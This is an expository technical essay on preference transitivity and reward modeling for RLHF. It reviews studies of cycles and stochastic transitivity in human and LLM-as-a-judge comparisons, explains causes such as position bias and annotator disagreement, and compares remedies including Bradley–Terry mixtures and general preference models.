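There is more evidence about AI judges than about people, because repeated judgments are easier to collect from a language model. In the studies closest to RLHF, a model judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

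Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's. For each instruction, they took answers from three models and had the judge compare all three pairs. They recorded the probability the judge assigned to each answer's label rather than counting its choices, and averaged this over both orders of presentation, with two calls per order.

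With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions gave a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% regardless of the gap in quality, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not distinguish the answers, so its choices depended on irrelevant features such as the order of the answers. Both judges date from 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

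Xu and colleagues computed these cycles from probabilities. A judge whose probabilities followed Bradley–Terry would produce no such cycles, although its single labels can form cycles by chance. Adding a fixed bonus for the answer shown first would not create cycles either, because averaging the two orders would keep the better answer's probability above one half.

A count of cycles ignores their size, so Xu and colleagues also measured how far each probability was from the one the product rule predicts from the other two pairs. The average discrepancy, which is zero when the product rule holds, was between 0.11 and 0.14 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and about 0.26 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two groups of models had the same cycle rate when GPT-4-Turbo judged them (4.0%) but different discrepancies (0.112 and 0.122).

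When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the 20 models they compared formed no cycles. Rare cycles appeared when they used a single call per comparison, with the answers in random order. However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of baseline. Under SST, a model that beats another should do at least as well against any third model, so the averaged win rates appear to violate SST even without a cycle. Averaging over instructions can create such violations by itself, so this does not prove that the judge lacked a scalar reward for each instruction.

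Jahan and colleagues tested three newer judges on long answers to questions. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, asked for each judgment three times, and took the majority.

| Judge | Triples forming a cycle | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

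The three judges agreed with people almost equally often, but their cycle rates differed by a factor of three. A low cycle rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge agrees with people. Swapping the order of the answers lowered agreement with people by nearly two percentage points for Llama and Gemini but hardly changed it for GPT-4o, so sensitivity to order may explain some of the difference in cycle rates.

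The rates are hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues because Jahan and colleagues do not state, where they describe the test, whether their total includes triples they call "not testable". A triple is not testable if, for example, the judge picks B over both A and C, since no result for A against C could then complete a cycle. If the total includes such triples, a judge who guesses makes cycles in 25% of triples. That rate rises to 33% if the total leaves out triples in which B wins both comparisons, and to 50% if it also leaves out those in which B loses both. Gemini's 15.3% could thus be anywhere from about three fifths to less than a third of the guessing rate.

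### Models stating preferences and facts

Other studies test a model's preferences, or its judgments of which of two statements is true. They show whether a scalar score can describe the model's choices in general, but a model could choose inconsistently between films and still judge answers consistently, or the reverse.

Choices between films were the most consistent. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed cycles. In choices simulated from each model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores, between 16.1% and 19.9% did, so the real choices were more consistent than Bradley–Terry predicts.

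The low rate of cycles is evidence that a ranking describes these choices well, but not that Bradley–Terry describes the probabilities. Jee and Shaw ran the models at temperature 0, where a repeated question got the same answer at least 96% of the time on average. A judge who always applied one fixed ranking would produce no cycles, but finite Bradley–Terry scores could not reproduce its choice probabilities of 0 and 1. The ranking also depended on the question. Three ways of asking which film the model preferred gave similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, which had correlations of about 0.3 with the other three.

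Chawla and colleagues sampled repeated answers, which let them test SST on the probabilities. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks had right answers and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine experiment. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

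With the wording and order fixed, every reported combination of model and task had a significantly larger SST deficit than the bootstrap predicted, at the 5% level or better. The excess is averaged over all triples, and the table gives each model's median across the eight combinations of wording and order, in percentage points.

| Task | Smallest excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Funnier joke | 1.1 (Gemma 4 31B) | 5.8 (OLMo 3 7B) |
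| Moral Machine | 2.6 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Larger city | 0.02 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 6.3 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Longer half-life | 1.9 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 7.7 (OLMo 3 7B) |

The excess of 0.02 points is statistically significant but too small to matter for almost any purpose, while 9.2 points is a serious failure for a scalar model. In the task most like judging answers, choosing the funnier of two jokes, the excess ranged from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Some of it may arise because the bootstrap uses average win rates instead of scores. The "MST" figures for the product rule cover almost the same range.

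An average can also hide violations concentrated in a few items. In the city task, 5.7% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's triples violated SST, but the rate was 13.8% among triples that included Denver. The model sometimes treated Denver, the 19th largest US city, as one of the very largest. A scalar score might therefore fit most items well and a few badly.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank moral principles consistently. They used one-sentence descriptions from earlier research of acts that each violate one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The model had to choose the worse of two violations. They presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 choice sets for each model. The five models were GPT-5.2,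 Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

They read choice probabilities from the first token of the response, the first unit of text a model produces, so there was no sampling error to allow for. They then checked each choice set against three conditions:

- A single ordering at the 1/2 threshold requires the model to choose the higher-ranked item of every pair at least half the time, which is WST. Of the 60 choice sets, 36 met it.
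- A single ordering at the 9/10 threshold requires the same with probability at least 0.9. Eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- A mixture of orderings requires that the probabilities could arise from drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice. Thirteen sets met it.

If choices come from a mixture of rankings, p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) cannot exceed 1 for any triple, because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 break this limit even though they satisfy WST, which only requires the choices to fit a single ordering at the 1/2 threshold. With seven items, the full mixture condition includes further inequalities.

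The models' choices fit a single ordering in 36 of 60 sets, which is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. If a model guessed the direction of each of the 21 pairs in a set, its choices would fit a single ordering about once in 400 sets. The test is also strict, because a choice probability of 0.49 instead of 0.51 on one pair can be enough to fail a set.

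The effect of order is more worrying, because swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. For Grok at one level of severity, harm to physical well-being moved from worst to second least bad. Position bias can even create a ranking. If the pairs always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation fits a single ordering perfectly, and swapping the situations reverses that ordering. Some of the 36 successes may therefore be weak evidence of how the models rank moral principles. Wasson and colleagues also had to turn off the models' reasoning to read the first-token probabilities, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they choose.

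When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, four of the five models satisfied both WST and the mixture condition. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did.

Averaging preferences over different situations can create a ranking that none of them supports. For example, suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in one situation, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 in another. The two sets form cycles in opposite directions, but their averages, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, satisfy WST with the ranking A, B, C and are also consistent with a mixture of orderings. Averaging over the two orders of presentation is still a sensible way to cancel position bias.

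The same caution applies to the absence of cycles between whole models in Xu and colleagues' data, because they averaged over instructions, and cycles on different instructions can cancel in the same way. A reward model has to score the answers to each prompt separately, so the cycle rates on individual instructions are more relevant to RLHF.

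## Explaining a violation and choosing a model

When a test rejects SST, or a cycle persists after many judgments per pair, the next step is to find the cause. Some causes require better data, some require a different model, and some leave a scalar reward usable. Faults in the test itself are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Order and wording

A judge that favours the answer shown first can produce a cycle without preferring any answer. Suppose three answers are equally good and an AI judge picks the first one shown 73% of the time. If the tester shows the pairs as 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each 73% of the time. If the lower-numbered answer always comes first, the cycle disappears, but the product rule still fails, because 1 beats 3 73% of the time and the rule requires 88%.

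The tester therefore needs to present each pair in both orders rather than fix one. If coming first adds a constant c to an answer's log-odds, the log-odds of i over j are r(i) − r(j) + c when i comes first and r(i) − r(j) − c when it comes second. Their average is r(i) − r(j), so a violation that disappears when the two are averaged came from position. The tester can also analyse each wording separately, as Chawla and colleagues did, to rule out an effect of pooling them. Their test with wording and order fixed doesn't rule out position bias, because the same item of each pair always came first within a condition.

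Xu and colleagues did compare both orders. They split the instructions by whether swapping the answers reversed any of the judge's three preferences. Cycles were much more common where at least one preference reversed. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, such reversals occurred on over 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, some cycles remained even where no preference reversed, so position bias was not the only cause. Averaging over the two orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with showing the answers in a random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles.

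### Judges who disagree

Pooling the choices of people who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The same cycle appears with groups of unequal size, as long as each has less than half of the annotators. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that a Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent the pooled preferences of some groups of consistent people.

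If annotators fall into two groups of unequal size, each with a fixed ranking, the majority preference always matches the larger group's ranking, so it can't form a cycle. The preferences can still violate SST. If 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. SST therefore requires A to beat C every time, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

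To check for this cause, a tester groups the choices by annotator and sees whether each person's choices satisfy the condition. Each annotator has to judge all three pairs, preferably several times. The check is impossible if the dataset does not identify annotators or if each annotator labelled only one pair.

A single judge can also change rankings over time. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer of two meeting places. A student repeatedly offers her a choice between two of three places. She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, so he concludes that her preferences are intransitive. Her choices violate WST, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

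### What choice proportions can show

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violating WST does not show that someone's preferences are intransitive. They propose testing whether a mixture of orderings could have produced the choices. For a mixture to fit choices among three items, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to between 1 and 2. This condition, which Wasson and colleagues also used, is known as the triangle inequality.

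The adviser's probabilities sum to exactly 2, so her cycle is the strongest a mixture can produce. Choices can also satisfy WST and violate the triangle inequality, so neither condition implies the other. For three items, WST excludes a quarter of the possible combinations of probabilities, and the triangle inequality excludes a third.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality on many sets of human and animal choices, including Tversky's gamble data. Violations were no more common than a 5% test would produce by chance. For Tversky's subject 1, for example, the frequencies of a over c, c over e and e over a sum to 2.15, which is less than one standard error above the limit of 2.

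Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that WST is a poor test and that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak. He objects that the triangle inequality has the same flaw, because it too uses only the proportion of choices for each pair. Suppose a person judges all three pairs once in each of 100 rounds:

| What the person does | A over B | B over C | C over A |
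|---|---|---|---|
| Follows ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34 | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Makes this cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in 34 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The two rows have almost the same proportions and both satisfy the triangle inequality, but the choices are transitive in every round in the top row and in no round in the bottom row. Birnbaum therefore wants researchers to record which choices occurred together in a round.

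Whether that helps depends on how often the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that choices are independent, as if the person drew a new ranking for each one. The combinations then add no information to the three proportions. A person who draws from the three rankings equally often would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 8/27 of rounds (about 30%), even though each ranking is consistent.

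Birnbaum assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a round and that the person sometimes answers in error. Asking about each pair twice in a round reveals the error rate e, because the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 32% of the time, the error rate is 20%. Birnbaum constructs a hypothetical dataset of 200 rounds that satisfies the triangle inequality. A model in which the true preferences are cyclic in 66% of rounds fits this dataset almost perfectly, while the best transitive model fits it badly.

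Birnbaum is right that proportions alone cannot settle the question, and he reports that existing data fit independent errors better than independent choices. The triangle inequality can still help rule out a pure mixture when the sum is clearly above 2, but a consistent person who makes more errors on one pair than on the others could also produce a sum above 2. With an AI judge, separate calls with the same prompt are independent, so grouping them into rounds adds no information.

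### Using response times to find real cycles

For people, response times provide evidence that choice proportions do not. If the noise in someone's choices is asymmetric, they may choose y more than half the time even though they prefer x on average. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) relies on two well-established findings, that people choose an option more consistently and more quickly when it is clearly better. Faster choices suggest stronger preferences at that moment, so response times help to show which option the person prefers on average.

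If these average preferences form a cycle, a mixture of rankings cannot explain it. Even if someone's utilities change between choices, the average differences in utility between A and B, B and C, and C and A must sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. Among the loops of options for which it could establish the preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were intransitive. The method doesn't carry over directly to AI judges, because their response times depend largely on output length and hardware.

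### Attributes that count in some comparisons only

In the most frequent real cycles in those datasets, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for much more money, which brought them back to their original option.

Tversky illustrated how this happens with job applicants scored on intelligence and experience. Suppose an employer chooses the more intelligent applicant if their intelligence scores differ by more than five points, and otherwise the more experienced one.

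| Applicant | Intelligence | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 |
| B | 104 | 4 |
| C | 108 | 2 |

The employer chooses A over B and B over C for their experience, but C over A for intelligence. A judge of answers could produce the same kind of cycle by choosing the more readable answer unless the gap in accuracy is large.

Tversky's additive difference model describes such a judge. It compares two items one attribute at a time and prefers x to y when

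φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0,

where u₁ is the value of an item on the first attribute and φ₁ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. If every φ simply multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum is the difference between two total scores, and no cycle is possible. If some φ shrinks small differences more than large ones, the preferences can form a cycle.

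This kind of cycle persists when one person judges every pair under fixed conditions, and its direction is predictable from the attributes. A tester can also edit the answers to be equally accurate, which should remove the cycle if accuracy was the attribute that judges considered only when the gap was large.

### Pairs that are harder to compare

If SST fails but moderate transitivity holds, some pairs may be harder to compare than others. In that case, the shortfalls should occur mostly in pairs of dissimilar answers. To check, a tester can add a slightly improved copy of one answer, like the bicycle with a bell, and see whether the copy and the original get almost the same results against a very different answer.

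In this case the score is still meaningful, but the assumption of a single link function fails. A developer can keep the score and also model the distance between answers, as moderate utility models do.

Disagreement between annotators can produce the same choice probabilities. In the example with 60% and 40% groups, B and C look easy to compare because everyone agrees about them, while A looks hard to compare with either. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from correlated noise, and such noise is one reason some pairs are easier to compare. Repeated judgments from identified annotators can distinguish the two explanations, because in a mixture of fixed rankings each person also chooses consistently when comparing A with B or C.

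### Keeping Bradley–Terry as an approximation

A developer may keep Bradley–Terry even though it is wrong. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training then finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closest here means having the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it.

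The result can therefore depend on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. In the cycle with three equal groups, equal numbers of comparisons give all three answers the same score. If the dataset has ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the fitted ranking is A, C, B. If it instead has ten times as many comparisons of B with C, the ranking is B, A, C.

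A good fit can also come from how the developer built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A developer who takes every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model creates this structure regardless of what people think of the answers.

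When judges compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues, and point out that the top-ranked answer may not be the one that a majority prefers to every other. In the 60/40 example, 60% of people prefer A to both B and C. But B has the highest average win rate, 70% against A's 60%, and the fitted model predicts that people choose B over A 58% of the time. Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on the aim, since everyone ranks B first or second while 40% rank A last.

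Xiao and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry does find the majority winner if each pair has exactly one label, and offer this as a reason RLHF works well in practice. But the theorem is about the majority winner in the collected labels, which may differ from the one in the population. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the 60/40 example, B wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, A wins both 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 24% of the time. With several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority choice for each pair. That method finds the majority winner given enough labels, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

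*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of several candidates, but not when the size of the reward affects training. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists, and in a cycle of three answers any ranking gets at least one pair wrong. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues train a classifier that is given only one of the two answers in a comparison and predicts whether it will win. This classifier also estimates an average win rate, so it would choose B in the 60/40 example.

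Averaging over many opponents helps when the aim is to rank whole models. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another in a round-robin tournament, instead of comparing each with a single baseline, and fitted Bradley–Terry to the results. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, rose from 95.0% to 96.4% with a correction for judges' preference for longer answers, and from 81.4% to 85.4% without it. Correcting for length therefore helped much more than the tournament did. With only 20 models, a gain of 1.4 points amounts to a few changes of place. A full tournament also requires 190 pairings instead of 19, although Xu and colleagues get nearly the same ranking by matching each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength.

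Another option is to remove the labels that create cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this to a judge's training data, discarding about a fifth of it. The share of answers involved in intransitive preferences fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The paper's measure counts a judgment as a tie if it changes when the answers are swapped, and treats A tying with B, B tying with C and A beating C as intransitive. A judge that ranks answers by a single score could produce that pattern by failing to notice small differences.

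### Fitting a mixture

If the cause is disagreement, the natural model is a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models. In the version that Chawla and colleagues fit, the choice probability is

p(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(i) − rₖ(j)) ].

Each component k has its own scores rₖ and a weight πₖ, and the weights sum to 1. The term αₖ is the probability that the judge flips a fair coin instead of using the scores. Three equally weighted components with widely spaced scores reproduce the three-group cycle. The model cannot produce a stronger cycle, because it satisfies the triangle inequality.

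Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry components predicts choices better than a single component. They split the pairs into five parts. For each part, they removed all comparisons of its pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing choices. The mixture matched or beat ordinary Bradley–Terry in most cases. The gains were largest for isotope half-lives and the Moral Machine dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

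For jokes, the task most like judging answers, the fits had more than one component for five of the seven models. So finding several components does not by itself mean that a mixture predicts better.

A component does not necessarily represent a set of values either. In the human Moral Machine data, the components are easy to interpret. One, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors protecting law-abiding, high-status people. But in the city task, two components for DeepSeek-R1 14B rank Denver third by population, while the largest component ranks it 41st. This looks like confusion about one city. Chawla and colleagues have not checked the components against independent evidence.

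A mixture also gives the developer several scores per answer. To use them in RLHF, the developer needs a rule for combining them or for deciding which score to use for which users. A plain average produces a scalar reward again.

### Modelling pairs directly

A general preference model drops the requirement that choices come from scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector instead of a number. With two coordinates, x and y, the log-odds of choosing i over j are

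s(i,j) = x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j).

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to x(i) − x(j), which is Bradley–Terry. If the vectors point in different directions around a circle, the preferences can form a cycle. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.69 for each answer over the next, which reproduces the two-thirds cycle. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of log-odds. The language model still processes each answer once, whereas a model that reads two answers together must process every pair.

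Zhang and colleagues constructed four datasets to contain cycles. Their model predicted every preference in these datasets correctly, while Bradley–Terry was right between 50% and 63% of the time. No scalar reward can get more than two thirds of the pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum, although they compare Bradley–Terry's performance to random guessing. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Their model's scores are the best from several vector sizes.

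The benefit for language models trained with the general preference model is less clear. In each of 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval, they had a higher win rate than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but their answers were also longer. After a correction for length, their win rate was lower in ten of the 12.

The main drawback is that there is no longer a single score to maximise, because how good an answer is depends on the answer it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues train the language model to beat a chosen opponent, usually an earlier version of itself. Each answer's average log-odds of beating a fixed opponent is a scalar reward, but changing the opponent can change which answer is best. In the three-group cycle, C is the best reply to an opponent that always gives A, and B is the best reply to one that always gives C. The alternative is to look for a policy that no opponent can beat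 more than half the time. For this cycle, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each.
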